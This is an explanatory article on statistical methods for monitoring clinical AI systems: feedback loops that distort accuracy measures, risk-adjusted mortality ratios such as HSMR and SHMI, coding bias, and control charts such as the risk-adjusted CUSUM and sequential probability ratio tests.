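Weighting rests on two assumptions. The first, conditional exchangeability, is that treated and untreated patients with similar records do not differ in some unrecorded way that affects their survival. Nobody can verify this from the data. The second, positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. Positivity fails if doctors trust a system enough to treat everyone it flags, so weighting works worst for the systems they rely on most.

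### Three ways to monitor a system that changes outcomes

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that includes several FDA researchers, applies this reasoning to continuous monitoring. It uses the example of a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. The model estimates two risks for each patient, one if the clinician books a five-day follow-up appointment and one if the clinician does not.

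Clinicians who trust the model book follow-up for the patients it ranks as most at risk, so fewer of those patients return. The hospital then observes a PPV that is too low. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of patients predicted to stay out of hospital who do so, looks too high.

The researchers compare three criteria that a hospital could monitor instead:

- **Average accuracy.** The PPV and NPV stay above set levels, after adjustment for who got a follow-up appointment. Clinicians understand these measures, but the averages can hide a failure in one group.
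- **Subgroup accuracy.** The PPV and NPV stay above set levels in each of several groups chosen in advance. The hospital needs more data to set those levels, and must allow for the extra false alarms that come from testing many groups.
- **Overconfidence.** In no group of patients is the predicted risk more extreme than the true risk by more than a small tolerance. With a tolerance of two percentage points, patients given an 80% risk must return at least 78% of the time, and patients given a 10% risk no more than 12% of the time.

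A hospital can check each criterion with observational data, where clinicians decide who gets follow-up, or with randomised data, where follow-up is assigned at random. The random assignment can favour the option that the model recommends, as long as the hospital knows the probabilities. It can then calculate the right weights from them without assuming exchangeability. With observational data, the hospital has to estimate the weights. For the two accuracy criteria, it therefore has to learn how clinicians respond to the system by running it for a while before monitoring starts.

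The overconfidence check needs no weights. It compares the model's predicted risk for the treatment option each patient received with that patient's outcome. With observational data, it still assumes exchangeability. It also needs a model that gives a separate risk for each option, and many hospital systems, including Epic's sepsis score, give only one number.

### Speed and false alarms in simulated monitoring

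Feng and colleagues tested all these options on simulated patients, together with a naive chart that ignored performativity. Each option used a version of the CUSUM, a control chart that adds up evidence patient by patient and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. They set the limits to keep the chance of a false alarm at 10% over 4,000 patients. In each of 12 scenarios, they shifted the true risk by 10 or 20 percentage points after patient 500. The shift affected either everyone or a subgroup of 35% to 40% of patients, and applied either only with follow-up or only without it.

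The naive chart raised the alarm fastest when the shift affected all patients, partly because its PPV had already dropped when clinicians began to follow the model, before anything had gone wrong. A drop like that can set off an alarm even when the system has no fault. In other scenarios, the chart was among the slowest to raise the alarm.

Among the charts that allowed for performativity, the overconfidence check was consistently the best at detecting the shift. Its advantage tended to be larger when the shift was small or affected fewer patients. It did best even though the researchers had set the limits for the two accuracy criteria in a way that made those charts more sensitive than usual.

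Randomising sped up detection when the risk had shifted for patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the risk had shifted for patients without follow-up. Without randomisation, the simulated clinicians sent most patients home without follow-up, so the observational data contained more of those patients. Randomising made little difference to the overconfidence check, and the researchers conclude that a hospital in this position could reasonably run that check on ordinary observational data.

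That conclusion depends on favourable conditions. The simulated patients had only two characteristics, both recorded, and clinicians' decisions depended on nothing else about the patient, so exchangeability held by construction. The researchers also treated the errors in their estimated weights as negligible. A real doctor may book a follow-up because a patient seemed confused at discharge. If the records do not mention the confusion, charts based on observational data would be less reliable than the simulations suggest.

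### Remedies and a correction

Ansari and colleagues consider three remedies that others have proposed, and find problems with each.

A hospital could withhold the system's output for some randomly chosen patients and measure the system's accuracy on them. This gives an accurate figure, but once clinicians depend on the system, withholding its output may put those patients at risk.

Another option is to include the treatment as an input to the model. This also requires the exchangeability assumption, and it can make the problem worse. Sicker patients get more treatment, so a model trained on past records often assigns higher risk to treated patients. When an alert leads to treatment, the predicted risk then rises as the true risk falls.

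The hospital could also track patient outcomes. Ansari and colleagues object that outcomes may improve because of the season, or fail to improve because clinicians distrust the system or have no effective treatment to offer. These are good reasons not to measure the model's accuracy by outcomes, but they matter less to a hospital that wants to know whether patients are better off.

Their own proposal is to correct the accuracy figures by adding back the outcomes the system prevented. In the example of the 1,000 flagged patients, suppose none of them would have had the treatment before the system was introduced, and the treatment lowers their risk of death by 20 percentage points. The system has then prevented 200 deaths. Adding these to the 200 observed deaths gives 400 out of 1,000, which restores the PPV to 40%. The same addition restores the sensitivity to 80%. The NPV needs no correction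 if alerts are the only way the system affects care, because patients without an alert then get the same treatment as before.

In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. But the correction's accuracy depends on the estimate of how well the treatment works. If the hospital believed the treatment lowered the risk by 25 points instead of 20, it would calculate a PPV of 45%. The method also works only for yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, which excludes a sepsis score that updates several times an hour.

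The correction can show whether a model has drifted, and by how much. Ansari and colleagues point out that the charts from Feng's team can show only that performance has changed. But to use the correction, a hospital must first estimate how many deaths the system has prevented, and if it could do that reliably, it would already know the result that matters most to patients.

### A test that assigns predictions at random

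All of these methods assume that the hospital already suspects performativity. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test for whether it exists, which a developer can run before building a model. The tester tosses a coin to give each person a positive or negative prediction, passes it on as if it were real, and waits for the outcome. The tester then uses a chi-squared test to compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. The coin toss makes the groups alike on average, so a significant difference means that the predictions affected the outcome. Comparing people whom a real model flags with those it doesn't would not show this, because a working model puts different kinds of people in each group.

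The number of people needed in each group depends on a and b, the rates of the outcome after negative and positive predictions:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

The chi-squared statistic must exceed 3.841 to be significant at the 5% level. Suppose 10% of patients die after a negative prediction and 8% after a positive one, because the positive prediction prompts treatment. The rates sum to 0.18, so the first bracket is 0.36 − 0.0324 = 0.3276. They differ by 0.02, so the second bracket is 0.0008. Dividing the first bracket by the second gives 409.5, and multiplying by 3.841 gives about 1,570 patients per group.

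Gower-Winter and Krempl describe such figures as the minimum for reliable detection, but a test of this size would detect the effect only about half the time. The formula gives the group size at which the expected chi-squared value just reaches the cut-off, and the actual value is about as likely to fall below that as above it. The hospital would need about 3,200 patients per group for an 80% chance of detection, the usual standard in clinical trials.

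Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small for a test of a given size to detect reliably. With 1,000 patients per group and a death rate of 10% after negative predictions, the rate after positive predictions would have to be about 7.5% for the test to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

The test can also miss large effects that cancel out. If treatment prompted by positive predictions saves 40 patients but kills 40 others through side effects, the two groups have the same number of deaths. So the lack of a significant result doesn't rule out performativity, though a significant result is good evidence of it.

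No hospital has yet provided data for the test. The researchers added artificial effects of predictions on outcomes to existing datasets, including two on breast cancer and diabetes, and then used records from a Japanese fashion website. The site had placed some recommended clothes at random positions on the page, and the researchers treated the positions as predictions and clicks as outcomes. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the test detected it in only about half of samples of 100,000.

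In medicine, the main obstacle to issuing random predictions is ethical. In the example hospital, where 5% of admissions have sepsis, about 160 of 3,200 patients given random negative predictions would have sepsis, and the system would tell their doctors that the risk was low. A random prediction that a patient is beyond help could lead doctors to withdraw care that would have saved the patient's life.

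A hospital could justify random predictions only where a wrong one cannot deprive a patient of useful treatment or lead to a harmful one, such as when predictions are used to decide who gets a reminder call. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that the test may be unethical in some settings, and suggest that where no other method can detect the effect, deploying a model at all may be inappropriate. For most clinical systems, a safer experiment is a randomised trial that uses the system's genuine predictions and randomises only which clinicians receive them or which patients they are used for.

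## Choosing an outcome and calculating expected deaths

A hospital first has to decide which outcome to count, whether it runs a randomised trial of an AI system or only monitors results over time. The outcome should matter to patients and be recorded in a way that doesn't depend on the AI system. It should also occur soon enough for the hospital to act, and often enough to distinguish a real change from chance.

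*The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) compares an operation with a 5% death rate to throwing a 20-sided die with one black face. In 1,000 throws, black comes up 50 times on average, but anything from 36 to 64 is normal. A hospital that does 1,000 such operations a year can therefore have a death rate between 3.6% and 6.4% without any change in its care. With 4,000 operations, the range narrows to 4.3–5.7%.

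### Deaths, readmissions, complications and late diagnoses

A hospital can count in-hospital deaths almost at once, but the count depends on where people die. Suppose 100 of the example hospital's 500 sepsis patients die within 30 days, 80 of them in the hospital. If the hospital starts moving ten dying patients a year to a hospice, its in-hospital deaths fall to 70, even though no patient lives longer. An AI system that advises on discharge could have the same effect. *A risk-model for hospital mortality among patients with severe sepsis*, whose data included only in-hospital deaths, lists differences in discharge practice among its possible sources of bias.

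Counting all deaths within 30 days avoids this problem, but the hospital has to link its records to death registrations. In 2024, a hospital organisation in north-west England submitted almost all its records for four months without patients' NHS numbers. As a result, analysts may have missed some deaths after discharge, according to NHS England's *palliative care coding* (2024).

Readmissions also appear within weeks, but a patient who dies cannot be readmitted, so a system that causes deaths can lower the readmission rate. Counting deaths and readmissions together removes that distortion. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* raises the further difficulty that one hospital may admit a patient whom another would treat and send home.

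Some complications depend more directly on how well staff do their work. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, give hospital-acquired bloodstream infection as an example. However, a complication is counted only if someone looks for it. If sepsis alerts prompt more blood cultures, the laboratory will confirm more infections even if no more patients have them.

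For a system that reads scans, the most direct outcome is a missed diagnosis discovered later, such as a cancer found after a clear mammogram. These cases can take years to emerge, and finding them requires following up the patients the system classified as healthy. For a sepsis alert, the number of deaths within 30 days is a better measure.

The hospital also has to choose the group of patients carefully. Suppose the alerts lead doctors to record sepsis in 100 additional patients with mild infections, two of whom die. The death rate among sepsis patients falls from 20% (100 of 500) to 17% (102 of 600), though the system has saved nobody. The hospital can avoid this by following everyone who arrives with signs of infection, whether or not doctors later record sepsis.

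### From individual risks to a mortality ratio

Risk adjustment allows for how ill patients were on arrival. An analyst usually begins by fitting a logistic regression model to past patients, ideally from many hospitals. The model gives each patient a probability of death, p:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a characteristic, such as age, and each b is a weight the analyst estimates from the data. Each characteristic multiplies the patient's odds of death, p ÷ (1 − p), by a fixed amount. In a model from AIHW, Australia's health statistics agency, each additional year of age multiplies the odds by 1.045, and the highest category of other illnesses multiplies them by 6.05.

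Suppose a 60-year-old emergency patient with no other illnesses has a 3% risk of death, or odds of 0.031. For a similar patient aged 80 in the highest illness category, the odds are 0.031 × 1.045²⁰ × 6.05, or about 0.45, which is a risk of 31%.

The analyst then adds up all the patients' risks to get the expected deaths. In the example hospital, deaths among the 500 sepsis patients rose from 100 to 115 in a year. The patients might have had these risks:

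| Risk of death | Patients, year 1 | Expected deaths, year 1 | Patients, year 2 | Expected deaths, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 280 | 28 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 155 | 31 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 65 | 52 |
| Total | 500 | 100 | 500 | 111 |

The standardised mortality ratio (SMR) is 100 times the observed deaths divided by the expected deaths. The SMR is 100 in the first year and 100 × 115 ÷ 111, or about 104, in the second. Sicker patients therefore account for 11 of the 15 additional deaths, and the other four could easily be due to chance.

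### The two English ratios

England has two well-known ratios of this kind. Brian Jarman and colleagues developed the Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio (HSMR) in 1999, and a private company, Dr Foster, made it famous through annual league tables. After a national review in 2011, the government commissioned a public alternative, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI).

| | HSMR | SHMI |
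|---|---|---|
| Deaths counted | In hospital | In hospital or within 30 days of discharge |
| Diagnoses | Originally 56 groups, covering 80% of hospital deaths | All, in 144 separate models |
| Social deprivation | Adjusted for | Not adjusted for |
| Palliative care | Adjusted for until 2024 | Not adjusted for |

According to NHS England's *SHMI statistical model data* (2026), the SHMI models use three years of data and adjust for age, sex, other illnesses, and when and how the patient came into hospital. They do not adjust for the severity of the main illness because national hospital records do not capture it, as the Health and Social Care Information Centre's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2015) explains. They also leave out palliative care because trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals, record it in different ways, and some may do so to improve their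 ratio.

NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers 9.3 million discharges and 282,000 deaths in the year to March 2026. Of 118 trusts, 11 had more deaths than expected and eight had fewer. NHS England calls a high value a "smoke alarm" that requires investigation. These figures came out in August, more than four months after the period ended, and cover whole trusts. A hospital checking one AI system can use the same method but needs to do its own count.

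Changing the model can also change how a hospital is rated. Barclay (2024), head of statistics at the company that then owned the HSMR, describes a new version that drops palliative care, adds a measure of frailty and includes 32 other illnesses instead of 17. The company wrote in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, that the new version moved nearly a third of trusts to a different performance band for 2022–23, even though the patients and deaths were the same. A hospital should therefore choose its model before it sees the results.

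NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* warns against ranking trusts by their ratios. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of how such a ranking can mislead. Two hospitals each admit 5,000 patients, and in both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of the others die. Nationally, the rates are 6% and 2%. The first hospital has 1,000 urgent patients, so it has 190 deaths against 140 expected, for an SMR of 136. The second has 4,000 urgent patients, so it has 160 deaths against 260 expected, for an SMR of about 61. The ratios differ only because the hospitals admit different mixes of patients. But when Pouw and colleagues recalculated the ratios of 61 real Dutch hospitals as if all had the same mix of urgent and non-urgent patients, the ratios changed by less than one point on average. The effect is probably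 smaller still when a hospital compares itself with its own past, unless its mix of patients has changed a great deal.

### How adjustment can add bias

Differences in record-keeping are a more serious problem. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) describes two imaginary hospitals with equally ill patients, equally good care and 1,500 deaths each. One records all its patients' other illnesses, and the model predicts 1,500 deaths. The other leaves many of them out, so its patients look healthier on paper and the model predicts only 743. The raw counts compared the hospitals fairly, but adjustment gives them SMRs of 100 and 202.

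Mohammed and colleagues found signs of the same problem in four hospitals in the English West Midlands. The hospital with the lowest HSMR recorded the most additional illness, although its patients did not otherwise look sicker than those at the other three. As coding became more complete at all four hospitals, the discrepancies linked to it shrank.

In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) reply on behalf of the unit that developed the HSMR that the two-hospital example is extreme and artificial, and that the effect should be judged by its size in practice. That is fair, but expected deaths can change substantially. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2013) found that deaths fell by 5% while the SHMI fell by 24%. Expected deaths must therefore have risen by about a quarter, although admissions rose by only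 8%. Older and sicker patients and fuller coding may each explain part of this.

The ratio alone cannot show whether observed or expected deaths have changed, so a hospital should plot the two separately. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, did this for a trust whose HSMR had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. Observed deaths had stayed steady, so the rise came from a fall in expected deaths.

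Mohammed and colleagues suggest finding unsafe variables by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. Age and sex would not change, but the list of the patient's other illnesses might. An analyst checking an AI system can similarly ask whether the recorded value would be different if the system were off.

Suppose a hospital introduces AI software that drafts clinical notes and suggests diagnosis codes. The software includes illnesses that doctors used to leave out, which raises expected deaths from 100 to 120. If 100 patients still die, the SMR falls from 100 to 83 and the software appears to have saved 20 lives.

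Measurements taken after the system has begun to affect care can hide harm in the same way. If a faulty system delays treatment, patients' blood pressure may be lower by the evening. A model that uses the evening reading will then predict more deaths, and the ratio will not show the harm. Length of stay, which the AIHW model includes, has the same problem. Diagnosis codes that do not show whether the patient already had the illness on arrival have it too, because a complication that the hospital caused can then raise the patient's predicted risk of death.

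The safest inputs are age, sex, the first vital signs on arrival, and illnesses recorded before the admission. The analyst should fit the model to patients treated before the hospital began using the system, then leave it unchanged. The model should exclude the system's risk score, the codes it suggests and the treatments it prompts. Excluding them leaves some real differences between patients unadjusted, but it keeps the system from improving its own result by changing the model's inputs.

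### How few deaths better care could have prevented

Even with a perfect model, the objection remains that most people who die in hospital would have died however good their care was. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), experienced doctors reviewed 3,400 deaths, 100 from each of 34 English trusts, and judged 123 of them (3.6%) more likely than not to have been avoidable. Lilford and Pronovost had earlier derived a similar figure, about one in 20, from an American study.

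Trusts with high mortality ratios had only a slightly larger share of avoidable deaths than other trusts. A ten-point higher HSMR was associated with a 0.3 percentage point increase in that share (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7). The SHMI result was similar, and neither association was statistically significant.

If all the extra deaths at a trust with an HSMR of 115 rather than 105 had been avoidable, the avoidable share of deaths would have risen by about eight percentage points. A rise of 0.3 points suggests that fewer than one in ten of the extra deaths were avoidable. Reviewers often disagree about individual deaths, but even if they had missed half of the avoidable ones, the proportion would be less than two in ten.

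Suppose 5% of the example hospital's 10,000 admissions end in death, so 500 patients die, 18 of them avoidably. If worse care doubles the number of avoidable deaths, 518 patients die and the SMR rises from 100 to about 104. Chance alone can put the SMR between about 91 and 109 in a given year. The hospital would need roughly a decade of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Comparisons between hospitals have the same weakness. *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality* (2012) estimates that if 6% of hospital deaths are preventable, at most 9% of the hospitals with the highest 2.5% of SMRs are also among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths.

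The calculation about chance still applies when a hospital compares its results under an AI system with the hospital's own past results, but part of this objection is weaker. Lasting differences between one hospital's patients and another's don't affect that comparison. The reviewers also judged deaths by the standards of ordinary care, and a new system might save people whom ordinary care could not, or cause far more deaths than ordinary lapses do.

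### Counting deaths from a single condition

Hogan and colleagues recommend using mortality ratios only for conditions with good clinical data that kill a large share of patients. Lilford and Pronovost make a similar exception for high-risk procedures that depend heavily on technical skill, such as heart surgery, but they add that the ratio becomes less informative as poor practice disappears.

The example hospital's sepsis alerts were supposed to save six lives a year. If the hospital counts the 500 deaths from all causes, chance shifts the count by about 22 in a typical year, and without risk adjustment it would need about a century to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If it counts only the 100 sepsis deaths, chance shifts the count by about nine, and the time needed falls to 17 years. Adding clinical data that separated patients as sharply as the risk table above does would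 reduce it to about 13 years.

The reply is right, but a single hospital cannot use deaths to confirm a benefit of this size. Thirteen similar hospitals could do so in about a year by pooling their patients. A single hospital can, however, detect a large harm. If the system caused 30 extra deaths a year among the 500 sepsis patients, the number of deaths would probably rise above the normal range within the first year.

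Small numbers and the choice of model are still problems when comparing deaths among patients with a single condition. In *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance*, a Dutch study of hip fractures, 6.6% of patients died within 30 days on average, and hospitals' ratios of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0 to 2. After adjustment, eight hospitals had significantly more deaths than expected, including five that were not outliers before adjustment.

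Coding can also change which patients are in the group. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* describes how new rules for recording sepsis in England changed which patients counted as having it, and therefore the expected death rate. Before pooling their sepsis deaths, hospitals would need to agree on a definition of sepsis based on measurements at arrival, and apply it to the years before and after the AI system was introduced.

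## Control charts that detect rising mortality

A hospital that compares observed with expected deaths once a year may leave patients exposed to a harmful AI system for months. Checking after every patient would reveal the harm sooner, but an ordinary statistical test repeated that often gives too many false alarms. Control charts allow frequent checks without so many false alarms.

Factories used control charts long before hospitals did. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (2018) explains that the charts separate common-cause variation, the ordinary ups and downs of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which has a specific, identifiable cause. Looking for a specific cause of common-cause variation wastes effort because none exists.

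### Why repeated tests give false alarms

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if a hospital uses it once. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each repeat, and a false alarm is certain if the testing continues forever.

St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in September 2000 because more patients seemed to be dying. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven tests to the hospital's 371 transplants since 1986. Within 30 days of surgery, 79 patients (21%) had died, against a benchmark of 15%. If the true rate had been 15% throughout, an ordinary test at the 5% significance level, repeated after each operation, would have had a 17% chance of raising a false alarm at some point in the series. Another test at the same level, for a death rate above 20%, would have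 had a 28% chance.

At the end of the series, three of the seven tests indicated too many deaths. Newspapers had reported eight deaths in the last ten cases, but the 30-day count was five. Eight deaths in ten operations had occurred only once, at operation 230, several years earlier. Poloniecki and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate of a test that a hospital chooses after seeing bad results. A hospital should therefore choose its chart and limit before it switches on an AI system.

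One remedy is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among all the planned tests, so that each has a much stricter cut-off. But successive tests use nearly the same patients, and treating them as separate makes the cut-offs stricter than necessary, so real harm takes longer to find. Sequential methods instead set the limit for the whole series. Some cap the total chance of a false alarm, while others, including the CUSUM, fix the average number of patients between false alarms.

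### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

*Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted the CUSUM to patients with different risks of death. The chart compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the risk-adjustment model correctly predicts each patient's risk of death, p. Under the second, care has worsened and every patient's odds of death are R times the predicted odds.

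The original odds are p ÷ (1 − p). Multiplying them by R and converting back to a probability gives a risk of Rp ÷ (1 − p + Rp). If the patient dies, the second hypothesis made the death more likely by this factor:

[Rp ÷ (1 − p + Rp)] ÷ p = R ÷ (1 − p + Rp)

If the patient survives, the same comparison gives:

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Rp)] ÷ (1 − p) = 1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp)

Evidence from successive patients multiplies, so the chart adds the logarithms of these factors. It adds log(R ÷ (1 − p + Rp)) after a death and log(1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp)) after a survival. The second figure is negative when R is above 1. The running total X after patient t, whose score is W, is:

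Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

The chart signals when X reaches a limit the hospital set in advance. Most users choose R = 2, which sets the chart to detect a doubling of the odds of death.

| Risk of death | Added after a death | Subtracted after a survival | Survivals that cancel one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.05 | 13 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.18 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.41 | fewer than 1 |

The death of a low-risk patient therefore counts for more than that of a patient who was already very ill. With a limit of 4.5, a chart starting at zero would signal after seven consecutive deaths among patients with a 5% risk of dying.

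The floor at zero stops a good record from hiding a later deterioration. When patients at 5% risk die at the expected rate, the total tends to fall by about 0.014 per patient, so without the floor it would be about −14 after 1,000 patients. If the odds of death then doubled, the total would have to regain those 14 points before the chart could signal.

Steiner and colleagues tried their risk-adjusted chart on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, and a chart without risk adjustment signalled that the trainees were doing better than their peers. The adjusted chart gave no such signal because the trainees had been given easier patients. The unadjusted chart also signalled that an experienced surgeon who took harder cases was doing worse, and that signal disappeared after adjustment. An unadjusted chart could likewise make an AI system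 look worse than it is if doctors used it mainly for their sickest patients.

Risk adjustment is only as accurate as the recorded risks. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons can inflate some risk factors "unwittingly (or knowingly)" and so always appear to do better than predicted. An AI system that influences the recorded risks could have the same effect, which is another reason to finalize the risk model before the system goes live.

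### How long a signal takes

Suppose the odds of death double for patients with a 5% risk, so that 9.5% of them die. The average score per patient is then:

0.095 × 0.644 − 0.905 × 0.049 = 0.017

At that rate the chart reaches 4.5 after roughly 260 patients. This estimate is somewhat too high, because the total cannot fall below zero when, by chance, few patients die. Steiner and colleagues calculated an average of 215 patients for the mix of patients at the British centre.

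The same limit gave a false alarm every 9,600 patients on average, or about every nine years at that centre. A lower limit detects harm sooner but gives more false alarms. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, use a limit of 2.9 for patients with a 5% risk, which gives a false alarm about every 1,300 patients. The simple division suggests that this chart would detect a doubling in about 170 patients instead of 260.

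Among CUSUM charts with the same interval between false alarms, those that use these scores detect the change they are tuned to soonest on average, at least when all patients have the same risk. A chart that summed observed minus expected deaths, with its limit set to give the same 9,600 patients between false alarms, took 485 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death.

The example hospital has 500 sepsis patients a year, of whom 100 would normally die. If a faulty AI system caused 30 extra deaths a year, a chart with R = 2 and a limit of 4.5 would signal after an average of roughly 265 patients, or a little over six months. By then about 16 patients would have died because of the system.

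### Small effects on many patients

If the risk of death rises by only a fifth, from 5% to 6%, the chart tuned to a doubling drifts downward even though care has become worse, because the average score is 0.06 × 0.644 − 0.94 × 0.049, or about −0.007. The chart drifts upward only when the true risk passes about 7%.

A chance run of deaths can still cause a signal, but this takes roughly 2,000 patients on average, and about one chart in seven would still not have signalled after 4,000. Steiner and Woodall simulated a similar change, with the death rate rising from 10% to 12.5% after the first 100 patients. At patient 200, 12% of the charts were above the limit. Tuning the chart to the smaller change raised this to only 15%, because 100 patients give little information about such a small difference.

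An AI system is more likely than a surgeon to have a small effect on a very large number of people. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same system, each on 1,000 patients a year, and it raises their risk of death from 5% to 6%. It would cause ten extra deaths a year at each hospital and 1,000 a year across all 100. Each hospital's own chart would take about two years to signal.

A single chart for all 100 hospitals would cover 100,000 patients a year. That volume would allow a stricter limit, with only one false alarm per 100,000 patients, and the chart could be tuned to R = 1.2. It would then detect the harm after about 3,500 patients, or less than two weeks, plus the 30 days needed to count each patient's outcome. A chart tuned to R = 2 with the same false-alarm rate would take about 8,000 patients. Pooling the hospitals shortens the wait far more than retuning the chart.

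But a pooled chart is just as sensitive to errors in the risk model. If changes in coding make expected deaths a sixth too low, observed deaths will be 20% above expected, and the chart will signal within weeks even though no patient has been harmed. Hospitals that pool their data should therefore compare their chart with one from hospitals that use the same coding rules but not the AI system.

### Sequential probability ratio tests

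The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, predates the CUSUM. It can use the same scores, but it has two limits and no floor. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, a 10% chance of missing a real change and R = 2, the limits are log(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = 2.89 and log(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25. If the total crosses the upper limit, the hospital concludes that the odds of death have doubled. If it crosses the lower limit, the hospital concludes that they have not, and the test ends.

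The test therefore suits a question that needs answering only once, such as whether a newly installed AI system is doing serious harm. The CUSUM is better for indefinite monitoring because it has no point at which monitoring stops with a finding that all is well.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied the method retrospectively to three sets of records: children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many children had died; patients aged 65 and over of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of the people in his care; and adult heart surgery. Analysts running a retrospective test like this already know where the harm is, an advantage they lack in real monitoring.

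*Following Shipman* (2003) applied CUSUM charts to 1,009 family doctors, with limits that allowed for the number of doctors and for unmeasured differences between their patients. The charts signalled for Shipman, but also for other doctors. An investigation of 11 of these other doctors found that a large share of the deaths had occurred in care homes, which probably explained many of the signals.

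A doctor who killed fewer patients a year than Shipman would have been much harder to detect. With about 3,600 patients, Shipman could expect around 40 deaths a year, and another 18 would not have exceeded the 99% limits on a yearly count. Over three years, control charts would reliably have detected only someone who killed as he did in the middle of his career, when he killed about ten patients a year in their homes. A faulty AI system that harms a few patients a year could also go undetected.

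The best evidence for sequential tests on hospitals comes from Massachusetts. In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011) ran the test, with the error rates and R given above, on 23,020 bypass operations from 2002 to 2007. They restarted it each year to compare its results with the state's yearly reports. The test flagged all five cases in which the state had found a hospital's death rate too high for the year, and gave one false alarm in about 80 other hospital-years.

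Five cases are too few to show how often the test misses a bad hospital, and four of the five came from the same hospital. The state's reports also used the same patients and risk factors, so the agreement does not show that either method identified poor care. The gain in speed is more convincing. The public did not learn of the first of these results until at least two years after the operations. An automated test could have warned the hospital within the year, although an average hospital did fewer than 300 of these operations a year, with only about five deaths.

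### Funnel plots and other displays

A funnel plot compares many hospitals at one time. Each hospital is a point, with its number of patients on the horizontal axis and its death rate on the vertical axis. Two curved limits show how far chance alone would usually move a hospital's rate from the average. The limits narrow towards the right because death rates vary less by chance when there are more patients. For the operation with a 5% death rate, the limits at 1,000 patients are the 3.6% and 6.4% given earlier.

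A point above the average on a funnel plot means little unless it is also outside the funnel's limits. In 2013 newspapers claimed that 13,000 people had died needlessly at 14 English hospital trusts. Spiegelhalter (2013) replied in *Have there been 13 000 needless deaths at 14 NHS trusts?* that about half of all trusts will always have more deaths than expected.

A funnel plot is slow to show a rise in mortality. Steiner and Woodall also object that someone has to choose an arbitrary period for adding up deaths. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 operations a year and the odds of death double at the start of October. Over the year it has about 61 deaths, or 6.1%, which is inside the funnel. A CUSUM would probably signal around the end of December or soon afterwards. Hospitals can use the funnel plot to find lasting differences between hospitals and the CUSUM to find changes within one.

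Surgeons often prefer a third display, the variable life-adjusted display, which plots expected minus observed deaths. They can read it as lives gained or lost, but it has no floor, so earlier good results can hide a later rise in deaths. Steiner and Woodall simulated surgeons with a 10% death rate who had six deaths in a row just before patient 100. At patient 100, every CUSUM was above its limit, compared with only 32% of the variable life-adjusted displays. They suggest showing surgeons the familiar display while a CUSUM runs in the background and generates the signals. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) proposes a chart that combines the two for the same reason. The staff who oversee an AI system may need something similar, since a running total of log-likelihood scores means little to most clinicians.

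### Anytime-valid tests for deployed models

A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, however high its limit. Newer methods called anytime-valid tests cap the chance of ever giving one, even if the hospital checks after every patient and never stops.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed such a test for machine-learning models in general. It ignores changes in the data that leave the model's performance almost intact. The steps are these:

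1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled cases from before deployment, and calculate an upper confidence bound for it.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as five percentage points.
3. As each new label arrives, recalculate a lower confidence bound for the error rate since deployment, using a formula that stays valid however often anyone looks.
4. Raise the alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from the first step by more than the tolerance.

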